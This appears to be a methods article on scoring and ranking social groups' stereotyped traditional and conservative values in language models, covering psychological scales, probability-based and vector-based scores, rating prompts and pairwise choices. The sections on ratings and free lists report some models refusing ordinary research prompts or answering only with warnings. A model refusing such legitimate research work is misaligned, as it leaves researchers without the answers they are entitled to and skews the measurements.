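# How Language Models Rank Social Groups on Traditional and Conservative Values, and How the Prompt Changes the Ranking

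## What it means to rank groups on traditional and conservative values

Large language models learn to predict and produce writing from huge bodies of text. They also pick up widely shared ideas about social groups from that text, for instance that farmers are traditional or that artists are liberal. Researchers can extract these ideas from a model, express each one as a number, and use the numbers to rank religious, political, occupational and ethnic groups on traditional or conservative values.

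The simplest way to rank groups on traditional values is to ask the model to score each one, with a question such as "How traditional, from 0 to 100, are farmers?" In an invented example, the model gives the Amish 97, farmers 78, nurses 55 and atheists 18. Sorting these scores from highest to lowest gives the ranking. With eighty groups, and each score averaged over several answers to reduce random variation, the list has a clear top and bottom, but scores in the middle are so close that a point or two can move a group several places.

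Even a question this short leaves open whose opinion the rating represents. It could be the opinion of Americans in general, of farmers about themselves, or of nobody in particular. *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations* (2025) calls the holder of the belief the "perceiver". Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2022), in *Theory-Grounded Measurement of U.S. Social Stereotypes in English Language Models*, specified the perceiver when they collected human ratings to compare with two early language models. They asked participants to rate groups on a 0–100 slider "as viewed by American society" and told them that their personal beliefs did not matter. The wording was meant to stop people from giving polite answers, but a few participants commented that they felt unqualified to speak for others.

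"Farmers are traditional" is a stereotype in the psychologists' sense. *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024) defines a stereotype as a characteristic associated with a social category. Under this definition, the characteristic need not be false or insulting. *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever, 2025) distinguishes stereotypes, which are beliefs, from prejudice, which is a feeling, and discrimination, which is conduct.

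A value attribution is, more narrowly, a model's judgement of what the members of a group value. Howard, Su and Fraser (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, studied these judgements with sets of pictures that show the same person in different settings, such as a church, a mosque or a Hindu temple. They had models list the person's moral, ethical and political values. Keeping the person the same helps isolate the effect of the setting, but for two of their six main models, at least 98 per cent of the apparent change in the lists was noise, since it also appeared when the setting stayed fixed.

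### Attributed values, expressed values and worth

Ranking farmers near the top of a "traditional" scale shows how a model describes farmers, not which values the model's own answers favour. To measure those values, researchers have the model answer a questionnaire as itself. *AI Psychometrics* used a 57-item values inventory in which each item describes a person ("Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her") and the respondent marks on a six-point scale how similar that person is to them. Other researchers have scored models on questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll.

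How much worth a model gives to a group's members is a separate question, which researchers measure differently, for example by making the model choose between the lives of people from different groups. The three measurements can give any combination of results, so researchers can't substitute one for another. A model could, without contradiction, rate evangelical Christians at 95 for "traditional", answer a questionnaire about its own values as a secular liberal would, and value an evangelical's life the same as anyone else's.

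### Four families of scale

"Traditional" and "conservative" are everyday words, and social scientists have turned them into numbers in at least four ways.

The scales that fit the farmer question most directly come from the ABC model. *The ABC of Stereotypes About Groups* (Koch, Imhoff and colleagues, 2016) presents this model, which is based on seven studies with 4,451 participants. Earlier researchers held that people judge groups mainly by warmth and competence. Koch's team thought no other dimension could show up in those earlier studies, because they mostly had people rate groups on these two and little else, so the team began without any scales.

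Koch's dissertation, *Good is generally more alike than bad in the information ecology* (2016), describes the steps in detail. First, 213 people in the United States each named 40 social groups without being given examples. Eighty groups appeared on more than a tenth of the lists, among them Whites, Democrats, atheists, teachers, Muslims and rednecks. Next, 843 other people judged how similar or dissimilar pairs of these groups were, without being told what to compare them on. The team then used multidimensional scaling to turn the average judgments into a map on which more dissimilar groups are farther apart.

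A map of this kind has directions but no labels. To find labels, the team had 620 more people rate the 80 groups on 24 candidate scales, each person on one scale, and then looked for scales that rise and fall together. Sixteen survived, in three bundles: Agency (power, status, wealth), Beliefs, and Communion (warmth, trustworthiness). The Beliefs bundle holds four scales:

- traditional–modern
- religious–science-oriented
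- conventional–alternative
- conservative–liberal

A group's position on the two-dimensional map predicted its Beliefs score very well, with a multiple correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.72 for Agency and only 0.23 for Communion. So people who were free to compare groups on anything had largely compared them on how traditional or progressive they seemed. America's polarized politics probably doesn't explain this alone, because the correlation for Beliefs was still 0.86 when German participants arranged 76 German groups on a screen by similarity.

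The single word "Beliefs" should be read with some caution. The two-dimensional map in the first study fitted the similarity judgements poorly by the usual standard, though later studies did better. More importantly for ranking, the four scales that make up Beliefs do not always move together. Raters tended to see groups they considered liberal or alternative as less powerful, and groups they considered science-oriented as somewhat more powerful. The link between conservatism and power was strong enough that the conservative–liberal scale only just met the team's rule for keeping a scale (it loaded 0.445 on Agency, against a cut-off of 0.45). A "most conservative" list and a "most religious" list would therefore probably differ on where they place groups such as the rich. *Social evaluations of scientific occupations* measured Beliefs with only three of the scales, leaving out traditional–modern,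 which was the scale most closely tied to Beliefs in Koch's data.

Supporters of the warmth-and-competence view and their opponents ran a joint project, *Groups' warmth is a personal matter*, with 2,356 people on four continents. They found that people agree less about how warm groups are than about their agency and beliefs. The greater agreement about beliefs is useful because a model's ranking on Beliefs needs some shared human ranking to be compared with. A newer review, *Dimensions of Stereotypes About Groups*, lists beliefs among six commonly used dimensions.

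The psychologist Shalom Schwartz started from what people want for themselves. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, sets out ten values that people in all cultures recognise and rank differently. Three of them bear on the matter here:

- **Tradition:** respect for, and commitment to, the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion.
- **Conformity:** holding back actions and impulses that might upset others or break social norms.
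- **Security:** the safety and stability of society, of relationships and of oneself.

Tradition and Conformity are closely related because both put the expectations of others above the self. Conformity means deferring to parents, teachers or bosses, whose demands can change, while Tradition means deferring to customs laid down in the past. Schwartz arranges all ten values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Tradition, Conformity and Security together make up "conservation", which sits opposite self-direction and stimulation. Samples from 67 nations fit this layout. Koch and colleagues noted the similarity to their own Beliefs dimension, but the ABC scales record how outsiders see a group, while Schwartz's questionnaires record what individuals consider important.

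Moral Foundations Theory, as Howard and colleagues summarise it, separates moral concerns about harm and fairness, which protect individuals, from those about loyalty, authority and purity, which hold groups together. Conservatives on average give the last three, called the "binding" foundations, more weight than liberals do. Religion is also linked to the binding foundations. One study that Howard and colleagues cite found more language of authority and purity in conservative Baptist sermons than in liberal Unitarian ones. They also report that a study of 25 populations cast doubt on whether the split between individual and binding concerns holds across cultures.

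The last axis is the World Values Survey's, which runs from traditional to secular-rational values. The survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes it as a measure of how important religious doctrine is in societies. *Cultural values* reports that this axis and a second one come from a statistical analysis of just ten survey items. The traditional end covers much more than religion. *The interplay of migration and cultural similarity between countries* lists parent–child ties, deference to authority and traditional family values, and *Cultural values and digital gap* adds opposition to abortion and divorce. A researcher can ask a model where plumbers or Democrats would fall on the axis, but the map places whole countries, so this goes well beyond the axis's original use.

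### Left-wing believers on each scale

A group would score high on some of these scales and low on others if its members pray daily, keep the fasts and holy days of their religion, and vote for the left because they want open borders and higher taxes on the rich.

Religious believers with liberal politics should come out on the ABC scales as traditional and very religious, but also as liberal. Suppose a model gives them 80 for traditional, 90 for religious, 55 for conventional and 20 for conservative. Their average is 61, the same as for a group that scores about 61 on every scale, but it describes the believers badly because their scores vary so much. They would rank near the top on "traditional" alone and near the bottom on "conservative" alone, and both rankings would be right.

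Schwartz's values can describe believers on the left more easily. He gives left-wing voting as an example. If it is most associated with Universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and for nature) and least with Security, its association with Tradition should fall somewhere in between, because Tradition lies between those two values on his circle. Believers on the left can therefore be high on both Tradition and Universalism while caring less about Security, though Tradition and Universalism will sometimes conflict.

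These believers are harder to place on the binding foundations. They probably score high on purity, and also on authority if it means scripture and clergy. If authority means the police and the nation, they may well score low. Their loyalty score depends on whether the group in question is the congregation or the country. They would most likely fall on the traditional side of the World Values Survey axis because religion weighs so much in it, though their views on national pride, and perhaps on divorce, would make their score less traditional.

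"How traditional?" and "How conservative?" are thus different questions, so swapping one word for the other in a prompt changes what the ranking measures. The swap will make little difference for many groups, because the two traits usually go together, but it matters for groups like this one, where they don't.

### What a low place means

On a scale from 0 (modern) to 100 (traditional), a score of 18 places atheists near the modern end. Nicolas and Caliskan call this direction, meaning which end of a scale a group is nearer to. They distinguish it from valence, meaning how favourable the description is, which the score does not measure. On some scales the two nearly coincide, as with intelligence, where "unintelligent" is almost always unfavourable. They tend to be less closely linked for beliefs, since "traditional" can be praise or criticism depending on the speaker.

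Which end counts as "high" is also arbitrary, as Nicolas and Caliskan note. They put conservative at the high end, whereas the ABC scales run from traditional at the low end to modern at the high end. Anyone comparing results from the two has to reverse one scale first, or they could mistake the most traditional groups for the least traditional.

Koch's human data support treating beliefs and warmth as separate. Across the 80 American groups, the correlation between Beliefs and Communion was −0.01, so people saw progressive groups as about as warm as traditional ones, on average. But they saw groups that were neither very rich nor very poor, and neither very traditional nor very progressive, as warmer than groups at the extremes. Groups at either end of a ranking on traditional values can therefore seem less warm than those in the middle.

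Researchers do not always separate direction from valence in their writing. The World Values Survey announcement describes the worldwide drift towards secular and self-expressive values as an "emancipatory moral progression", which praises one end of the map. A model trained on a lot of such writing may well have learned to favour that end as well as where to place groups, so the two are worth measuring separately.

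A rank correlation measures how similar two rankings of the same groups are, whether they come from two models or from a model and a survey. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means the same order, −1 means the exact reverse, and a value near 0 means little or no relation. Kendall's tau compares the number of pairs of groups that the two rankings put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders, while Spearman's rho is based on how far each group's position differs between the rankings. If a second model swaps farmers and nurses in the four-group list above, one of the six pairs changes order, and tau drops from 1 to 0.67.

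Both measures compare only the order of the groups, not their scores. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) used Spearman's rho to compare a model's ranking of groups with a human ranking, though on warmth and competence rather than beliefs. The agreement was strong for competence and moderate for warmth, even though the model described the groups more positively overall than people did. Similarly, a model that rated every group ten points more traditional than people do would still get the maximum value of 1.

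## Scoring groups from a model's word probabilities and internal vectors

In 2022, Cao and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa, two masked language models several generations older than today's chat models. Given a sentence with a gap in it, these models assign every word in their vocabulary a probability of filling the gap. They could not have answered a question like "How traditional are farmers?", so the team gave them sentences such as "Mechanics are □" and calculated how strongly each group's name shifted the models' predictions towards one adjective or another.

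They did this for 53 groups, among them the Amish, atheists, Republicans, refugees and mechanics, using the ABC model's 16 scales, each a pair of opposite adjectives. A group's score on a pair is its score for the right-hand adjective minus its score for the left-hand one, so a positive number on traditional–modern means modern. The team also tried averaging in near-synonyms for each adjective, but dropped them because they did not improve agreement with people. Dropping them was probably better for the Beliefs scales, since the synonyms for "modern" included "radical" and those for "conservative" included "Republican".

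### The log-probability score

The probability of "traditional" after "The Amish are" is a poor measure by itself, because some adjectives are common after any group's name. The increased log probability score corrects for this. It divides by the adjective's probability when the group's name is blank too:

score(group, adjective) = log ( P(adjective | "group are □") / P(adjective | "□ are □") )

A positive score means that naming the group makes the adjective likelier. Here is a traditional–modern ranking worked out from invented probabilities, with natural logarithms:

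| Sentence | P("traditional") | P("modern") | Traditional–modern score |
|---|---|---|---|
| □ are □ | 0.001 | 0.002 | |
| The Amish are □ | 0.020 | 0.0005 | −4.38 |
| Mechanics are □ | 0.002 | 0.002 | −0.69 |
| Atheists are □ | 0.0005 | 0.004 | 1.39 |

For the Amish, "traditional" is 20 times as likely as it is when the name is left blank, which gives a log ratio of 3.00. "Modern" is a quarter as likely, which gives −1.39. Subtracting the first from the second gives −4.38, far on the traditional side.

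The correction is the same for every group on a given scale, so it does not change their order. Here it lowers all three scores by 0.69. Without it, mechanics would score exactly 0 and look neutral. The correction also matters when comparing different scales within one group, for instance whether the Amish are more strongly "traditional" than "poor".

Both models split some longer adjectives into pieces, and the existing code for the score used only the first or last piece. Cao and colleagues wrote a version that correctly combines the probabilities of all the pieces, but BERT's agreement with people fell from 0.094 to 0.015 on Kendall's tau, while RoBERTa's barely changed.

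### The sensitivity test

Cao and colleagues also proposed their own measure, the sensitivity test. They reasoned that two adjectives can be equally improbable for different reasons. For example, a model's training data may include very little about blind people and a great deal about men, so a few more examples could change its predictions about blind people but not about men. The test is meant to capture this difference by measuring how much the model would have to change before a given adjective became its top prediction.

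A masked model reads the sentence and condenses it into a vector, h. Its last layer is a large table of numbers, A, with one row for each word in the vocabulary. Multiplying the two gives every word a raw score, and the word with the highest raw score is the model's top guess. The test looks for the altered table A′ that is closest to A and in which the chosen adjective beats every other word by at least 1:

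Δ(group, adjective) = the smallest ‖A′ − A‖² for which (A′h) of the adjective ≥ (A′h) of every other word + 1

The team found this minimum with a method from a blog post by Daumé and Kumar (2017), *column squishing for multiclass updates*. The post gives an example with three labels whose raw scores are 0.90, 2.26 and 0.26. The smallest change that puts the first label ahead by 1 raises its score to 2.08, lowers the second to 1.08 and leaves the third unchanged. Putting the third label ahead by 1 requires raising its score to 1.81 and lowering both of the others to 0.81, which makes the sum of squared changes about 1.6 times as large.

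The derivation in the post also shows that the test's result depends only on the length of h and the gaps between the raw scores. The number of training examples about blind people can affect the result only through these quantities, so the test measures confidence less directly than its motivation suggests.

The last step compares the cost for a group with the cost when the group's name is blank, and here the published formula has a sign problem. It reads:

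SeT(group, adjective) = log ( Δ(group, adjective) / Δ(□, adjective) )

Suppose the distance to making "traditional" the top word is 2 for the Amish and 6 with the name blank. The shorter distance means that the Amish are closely tied to "traditional", but the printed formula gives them a score of log(2/6), or −1.10. According to the paper's text, the test returns the *negative* distance, and higher scores in its results mean stronger associations. The printed formula therefore reverses the ranking. It needs a minus sign in front, which makes the score here +1.10.

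### How well the scores match people

Cao and colleagues collected human ratings for 25 of the groups. They paid 247 people, discarded the answers of 114 who failed attention and consistency checks, and kept 20 ratings per group. The 25 groups include Christians, Muslims, Mormons, Jewish people and Buddhists, but not the Amish, atheists, Democrats, Republicans, doctors or mechanics. The study therefore has no human ratings to check the results for its two political groups, which are the obvious test of a conservative–liberal scale.

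RoBERTa with the sensitivity test agreed most closely with people, with a tau of 0.199, compared with 0.116 for BERT. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.199 means that the model and the raters put about 60 per cent of pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The team also reported "precision at 3". To calculate it, they took the three adjectives most strongly tied to a group at each end of the scales and counted how many were on the same side of 50 in the human ratings. RoBERTa scored 0.653, or about two in three, and BERT scored 0.613.

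Neither number measures how well the models rank groups. The paper's detailed results give one tau per group, calculated across the 16 scales, so each tau compares the order of traits within a group, such as whether elderly people are more traditional than they are wealthy. The paper doesn't explain how it combined these into 0.199, but their plain average is 0.197. Ranking groups requires comparing them on the same scale. A model could order every group's traits quite well and still be wrong about which group is the most traditional.

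The results for individual groups also vary a lot. RoBERTa's tau was 0.70 for elderly people but −0.08 for Mormons, while BERT's values for the same groups were 0.40 and 0.28. For Muslims, RoBERTa's tau was 0.25 and BERT's was −0.23. Because each ranking covers only 16 traits, most values below about 0.4 could be due to chance.

The paper doesn't print the models' places for the 53 groups on traditional–modern or conservative–liberal. It does print average human ratings on these scales for four groups, split by the race of the rater. Lower numbers mean more traditional or more conservative:

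| Group | Traditional–modern, white raters | Conservative–liberal, white raters | Traditional–modern, Black raters | Conservative–liberal, Black raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 31.7 | 56.8 | 53.7 | 67.7 |
| Men | 53.3 | 40.8 | 67.0 | 82.0 |
| White people | 60.8 | 43.0 | 80.3 | 71.5 |
| Women | 61.8 | 61.7 | 64.8 | 71.3 |

White raters scored Black people as by far the most traditional of the four groups, but as more liberal than men or white people, so the order changes when "conservative" replaces "traditional". Black raters ordered the groups differently, although all raters were supposed to report the view of American society. The results from Black raters are rough because only about 15 per cent of the raters were Black, or around three per group.

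An average also hides disagreement. Cao and colleagues point out that an average rating of 50 can mean that everyone chose 50 or that half chose 0 and half chose 100. And people who rate "men" may be picturing straight white men, an assumption that is probably also present in the text used to train models.

The team also used RoBERTa and the sensitivity test to score pairs of identities, including left-wing believers. When a name combined a religion with a party, as in "Catholic Democrat", its scores across the 16 scales correlated at 0.38 with those of the religion alone and at 0.27 with those of the party alone. The combined identities thus scored somewhat more like the religion than the party, though these figures don't isolate the Beliefs scales. Some combinations gave odd results, such as "female doctor" scoring higher than either "female" or "doctor" on both "traditional" and "alternative".

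### The choice of sentence

All of these scores depend on the sentence around the gap. Cao and colleagues wrote templates that included questions ("Why are [group] □?"), reported beliefs ("People think that [group] are □") and comparisons. For the sensitivity test, the best template for RoBERTa was "That [group] is [trait]", and the best for BERT was a combination of "All [group] are [trait]" and "[Group] should be [trait]".

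"Best" here means closest to human ratings. The team tried the templates on four pilot groups (Asian people, Black people, Hispanic people and immigrants), with five human ratings for each, and kept the one or two that gave the highest tau. Choosing templates this way builds some agreement with people into the result. The chosen templates gave a tau of 0.253 for RoBERTa and 0.214 for BERT on the pilot groups, but 0.174 and 0.093 on the 21 groups not used to choose them. The sensitivity test also lost its advantage on those 21 groups, where the corrected log-probability score reached 0.173 with RoBERTa.

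The pilot groups are also a concern for a ranking on traditional values because they include no religions, occupations or political parties. A sentence that works for ethnic groups may not work for Mormons or mechanics.

"Should be" is also a problem because it expresses a norm. People write that politicians should be honest partly because they suspect that many aren't. Similarly, "conservative" might be a likely word in "Teenagers should be □" because it reflects what adults want from teenagers, even if nobody thinks of teenagers as conservative. BERT's scores combine this kind of sentence with a descriptive one, while the human raters answered only a descriptive question about how society sees each group.

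### Axes built from word vectors

Researchers can also score groups from the model's internal vectors, without having it fill a gap in a sentence. A language model turns each word of a sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers, and words that people use in similar ways tend to get similar vectors. Cao and colleagues tried one such measure, which compares the direction of a group's vector with the directions of the trait words' vectors. It did poorly with RoBERTa (a tau of 0.019).

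Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues (2024), in *Profiling Bias in LLMs*, built whole axes instead, including one from progressive to traditional and one from non-religious to religious. They did it in four steps:

1. They took lists of words from a psychologists' dictionary. The traditional end had 12 words, such as "conventional" and "conservative", and the progressive end had 16, such as "modern", "liberal" and "democrat". The religious end had 18 and the non-religious end 10.
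2. They put each word into up to five example sentences, ran these through the model and averaged the word's vectors.
3. They averaged the words at each end and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's space, which serves as the axis.
4. They did the same with the names they wanted to place, in neutral sentences such as "This is Mary", and calculated each name's position on the axis.

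An axis is a = p(high end) − p(low end). The positions d of a vector x are d = (aᵀ)⁻¹x, where a now holds all seven of the team's axes. Because there are far fewer axes than numbers in x, the inverse must be approximate. It finds the mix of axes that comes closest to reproducing x, so a group's position on one axis depends on which other axes are included. With a religion axis included, some of what makes Mormons look traditional may count as religious instead, and they could rank lower on the traditional axis.

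The axis also has "conventional" and "conservative" at the same end, so left-wing believers would get a single position for both.

To test the axes, the team checked whether each model put new dictionary words on the correct side. On the progressive–traditional axis, accuracy ranged from 0.58 to 0.87 across twelve models. The lowest figure is hardly better than calling every word progressive, which would score 0.57. The results for religion are harder to trust. Gemma-2B scored 0.96, but 142 of the 148 test words were religious, so calling every word religious would also score 0.96.

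Schuster and colleagues then placed 100 common female names and 100 common male names on both axes. In six of the twelve models, the male names were closer to the traditional end, while the religion axis showed no clear pattern. These gender comparisons are the only results on the two axes that bear on a ranking. The team placed no religious, political or occupational groups, though the method could be applied to "This is a farmer" as easily as to "This is Mary".

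In *How Does Stereotype Content Differ across Data Sources?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2024) built similar axes for six dimensions, including Beliefs, and used them to score sentences about ten occupations, such as farmers, nurses, scientists and bankers. The sentences came from crowd workers, Twitter and ChatGPT. They replaced the occupation in each sentence with "these people" before scoring it, so that the score would reflect the sentence's content and not the scoring model's associations with the occupation.

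Their figures, unlike the main ones in Cao's study, test a ranking of groups within a dimension, using Spearman's rho against human ratings of how traditional and conservative each occupation is. Beliefs was one of the two dimensions that the method estimated less accurately, while it estimated morality and status well from every source of free text. Statements about beliefs were also rarer in the sentences. People and models may not say much about how traditional nurses or bankers are, which leaves little text to score.

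### What carries over to chat models

The log-probability score works on any model whose word probabilities are available. The sensitivity test and the vector axes need the model's internal numbers, so outsiders can use them on models with published weights but not on closed ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. A follow-up study by Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2023), *Multilingual large language models leak human stereotypes across language boundaries*, kept the sensitivity test for a multilingual BERT and the log-probability score for another older model. For GPT-3.5, a chat model, the study instead used a prompt to choose between two traits as the theme of a story, because people use that model to produce text.

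When a model's weights are public, these methods can show associations it learned from its training text, even if its answers are cautious. Training a model to follow instructions doesn't seem to erase these associations. Schuster and colleagues got similar gender profiles from the original Llama-3-8B and from a Llama trained to follow instructions, though the comparison is loose because the second model was also smaller and newer.

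However, an association inside a model does not necessarily affect its answers. Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) studied three open models in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, using questions such as whether a grandfather or his grandson was struggling with a phone. They trained simple classifiers on each layer's vectors to tell a correct answer from a stereotyped one. The classifiers worked best around the middle layers of Llama and somewhat later in the other two models. The researchers then estimated how much each layer affected the model's choice of answer. The effect was greatest at the last layer, which came 36 to 53 per cent of the model's depth after the layer where the classifiers worked best.

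The study covered age, gender, disability and similar categories, but not religion or politics. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about axes like Schuster's, which average the vectors over all layers. A group could be near the traditional end of such an axis without the model rating it as traditional when prompted.

Chat models can also respond differently depending on the task. *StereoTales* (2026) tested 23 models in ten languages and found harmful stereotypes in stories from every model. According to Giskard, which ran the study, every model, when asked to judge them, classed some of the associations it had produced as harmful.

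## Asking a model to rate, describe or compare groups

With a chat model, researchers can leave the probabilities and vectors alone and ask about farmers in plain English, as a survey would. They can ask for a number, for a list of words or for a choice between two groups. To rank groups by how traditional they seem, the prompts might read:

| Procedure | Prompt | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | "From 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), how traditional does American society consider farmers?" | 4 |
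| Free list | "List 20 single words that most Americans would use to describe farmers." | hardworking, rural, traditional, … |
| Comparison | "Which group do most Americans see as more traditional, farmers or nurses? Name one." | farmers |

### Ratings

Asking for ratings takes one question per group and produces numbers that the researcher can sort into a ranking. In *STEREOMAP*, Jeoung, Ge and Diesner (2023) adapted their questions from psychologists' surveys about warmth and competence. They told three models, including GPT-3.5, that they wanted to know how others saw each group, not what the model personally believed. They asked for ratings from 1 to 5 and averaged ten runs. In a longer version, the model listed five keywords for the group and gave its reasons before rating it. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) also uses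 the rating format, collecting 272 ratings per model across 34 regional identities and eight traits.

Many groups get the same rating, so sorting by rating can't fully rank them. In *SCoUT* (2026), Wu, Li and Xue scored 98 groups with STEREOMAP's method, and more than a third received the same score for warmth.

Models often use only some of the values on a scale, so a finer scale helps less than one would expect. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), models scored political texts from 1 to 9, for instance on how negative a campaign advertisement was. Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. On scales from 0 to 100, models often choose multiples of 5 or 10, perhaps because round numbers are common in their training text. In one large training set, "25 percent" appears about five million times, while "24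 percent" and "26 percent" appear about a million times. If a model uses only multiples of 10, eighty groups share eleven values, an average of about seven groups per value.

Licht's team got around this with the probabilities behind the answer. A model that replies "7" has also given some probability to "6" and "8", and a weighted average makes use of it:

score = (1 × P("1") + 2 × P("2") + … + 9 × P("9")) / (P("1") + P("2") + … + P("9"))

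Suppose a model gives farmers a probability of 0.6 for "7", 0.3 for "8" and 0.1 for "6", and gives plumbers 0.6 for "7", 0.1 for "8" and 0.3 for "6". Its most likely answer is 7 for both, but weighting each rating by its probability gives farmers 7.2 and plumbers 6.8, so farmers rank higher. In Licht's tests, these weighted scores matched human judgements better than plain ratings did. The gain depends on the model being somewhat unsure. The larger Llama model put most of its probability on a single number, so weighting smoothed its scores less. If a provider doesn't reveal probabilities, averaging many answers to the same question approximates the weighted score but costs more.

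Ties are less of a problem with few groups, but the range can still shrink. For *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ruby Ostrow and Adam Lopez tested GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a small Llama 2 model in August 2024. Each model rated seven groups (women, men, nonbinary people, gay men, lesbians, bisexual people and heterosexual people) on 22 traits, at least ten times per trait. A shorter version of the survey was answered by 97 people.

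The average human ratings ran from about 2 to 4 on the five-point scale, while the models' averages all fell between 3 and 4. GPT and Llama still kept much of the human order. Like people, they rated women highest on warmth and men highest on competence, with bisexual people, gay men and lesbians clustered in the middle. Gemini was the exception, tending to give lower competence ratings to the groups it rated as warmer. The models' narrower range doesn't lower a rank correlation, but it leaves such small gaps between groups that a slight change in the ratings could reorder them.

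Ostrow and Lopez also had the models select the one word from a list that best described each group. People could choose from ten favourable words and their opposites, such as "warm" and "cold". The models could choose only from the favourable words, because they generally refused to use the others, so they had no way to express a hostile stereotype. Llama refused the selection task so often that the results exclude it. Each question also yields only one word, so ranking groups this way takes many repetitions.

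Refusals depended more on the type of question than on the group, which is better for a ranking because a model that refused only for certain groups would leave gaps in it. GPT answered every survey question. Gemini refused about a third of the prompts in a pilot, so the researchers switched off its safety settings. Gemini's scores therefore come from a configuration that ordinary users may never encounter. A scale from "traditional" to "modern" may provoke fewer refusals than one that includes "cold" or "incompetent", since neither end is an insult, but the study didn't test this.

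### Free lists

A rating prompt names the trait, so the model has to rate how traditional a group such as nurses is, even if the association is very weak. Researchers can see whether words about beliefs appear at all by asking for a free list instead, because that prompt doesn't mention the trait.

In the largest study of this kind, Nicolas and Caliskan asked models to list characteristics of social groups. They started with 87 prominent groups in the United States, including Catholics, Muslims, atheists, Republicans, Democrats, bankers, nurses, rednecks and hippies. Because a single name can be misleading, they collected 1,366 terms for these groups, nearly 16 per group on average. The rich, for example, also appeared as "wealthy" and "millionaire". For each term, they used the prompt "List 50 characteristics that you believe most Americans would think describe [target]". They tested GPT-3.5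 (then the free version of ChatGPT), Mixtral 8x7B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They reworded the prompt for Llama 3 because it was a base model, trained only to continue text and not to chat.

The models often gave fewer than 50 words. ChatGPT produced only warnings when asked about Black people, so the researchers had to drop the group from its results.

They then looked up every word in dictionaries of stereotype content, which hold more than 15,700 terms sorted into dimensions such as morality, status and beliefs. Each word in the Beliefs dictionary also has a direction, from −1 for liberal or secular to +1 for conservative or religious. Words about anything else, such as "friendly", count as missing, not as zero. A group's Beliefs score is the average direction of the remaining words.

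Suppose a model's list for Catholics contains ten words about beliefs, nine conservative or religious and one liberal. The score is (9 − 1) / 10, or 0.8. If the list for accountants contains only one such word, "conservative", accountants score 1.0 and rank above Catholics. The word may not refer to politics, since people also call accountants conservative when they mean cautious, but dictionary-based scoring counts both meanings the same way.

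This problem is likely to be common, because most of what the models listed had nothing to do with beliefs:

| Source | Average Beliefs score | Share of words about beliefs | Average favourability of those words (−1 to +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.001 | 6.9% | −0.058 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 0.051 | 10.2% | 0.192 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.012 | 8.0% | 0.246 |
| Llama 3 8B (base) | 0.25 | 6.6% | −0.105 |

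On average across all groups, about five of 50 words (ten per cent) are about beliefs, or about three for Llama. Catholics and Republicans presumably get many more, which would leave nurses or gamers with one or two. Pooling 16 terms per group helps, but the groups with the fewest belief words will still have the noisiest scores, and noisy scores tend to end up at the top and bottom of a ranking.

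The number of words about a dimension is worth reporting alongside the score. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) showed in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* that the two are nearly independent for warmth and competence. In ChatGPT's lists, the direction of a group's warmth words (warm or cold) explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in how many of its words were about warmth. Christians and Hindus scored as equally warm, for example, but warmth words made up much more of the list for Christians. Similarly, two groups could both score 0.8 on beliefs, one from a list almost entirely about religion and the other from a few stray words.

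The averages in the table are little guide to any ranking, because a model could average exactly zero with evangelicals at one end and hippies at the other, or with every group at zero. The two chat models and the human participants all averaged close to the middle of the scale. The Llama base model's descriptions were clearly more conservative. Its words about beliefs were slightly unfavourable, as people's were, while the chat models' words were favourable. Chat training may explain some of this difference, but the Llama model was also small and had a different prompt, so we can't tell from this comparison.

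The scores support treating direction separately from favourability. Nicolas and Caliskan also asked each model to rate, from 1 to 5, how positively American society views each group, and tested which features of the lists correlated with the ratings. For Beliefs, the strongest correlation was about 0.1 in the two chat models, roughly half the figure for morality.

This scoring represents left-wing believers poorly because the dictionary puts religion and politics on one scale. "Devout" counts as +1 and "liberal" as −1, so a group that a model describes with both words scores zero. A group that the model describes as neither would have no score, or a zero from a few moderate words. Telling these cases apart requires coding religious and political words separately.

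The preprint doesn't list the groups in order of Beliefs score, but the researchers put their data in an online repository, so a reader could work out the order for these three models. All three are now several generations old.

*What Are Chatbots' Stereotypes About?* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2025), the later conference version, added ChatGPT 4.5 and found that a model's list for a group helped predict what the model wrote in stories about that group. It also compared prompts about society's stereotypes with prompts about the model's own. Both produced largely the same dimensions, though some came up more often with one type of prompt than with the other. "Beliefs" was a topic under both, but the ranking of groups on it could still differ.

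### Choices between two groups

Asking a language model which of two groups is more traditional avoids the bunching of ratings, because the model picks a group instead of giving a number. A statistical model then turns many such choices into scores.

The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952, gives each group i a score z such that

P(i chosen over j) = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_i) + e^(z_j))

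The difference between two groups' scores is then the logarithm of the odds that the model chooses one over the other. Suppose a researcher asks about three pairs 100 times each, with these invented results:

- Amish over farmers: 80 times
- Farmers over atheists: 90 times
- Amish over atheists: 97 times

Odds of 80 to 20 put the Amish log 4, or 1.39, above farmers, and odds of 90 to 10 put farmers log 9, or 2.20, above atheists. If atheists are set at 0, farmers score 2.20 and the Amish 3.58. The gap of 3.58 between the Amish and atheists predicts odds of 36 to 1, or about 97 times out of 100, which is what the researcher observed. Real data never fit this neatly, so a program finds the scores that make the full set of observed choices most probable.

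Thurstone's model is older, from 1927, and assumes that a group's position varies a little each time someone judges it, following a normal distribution. The group that happens to be higher at that moment wins:

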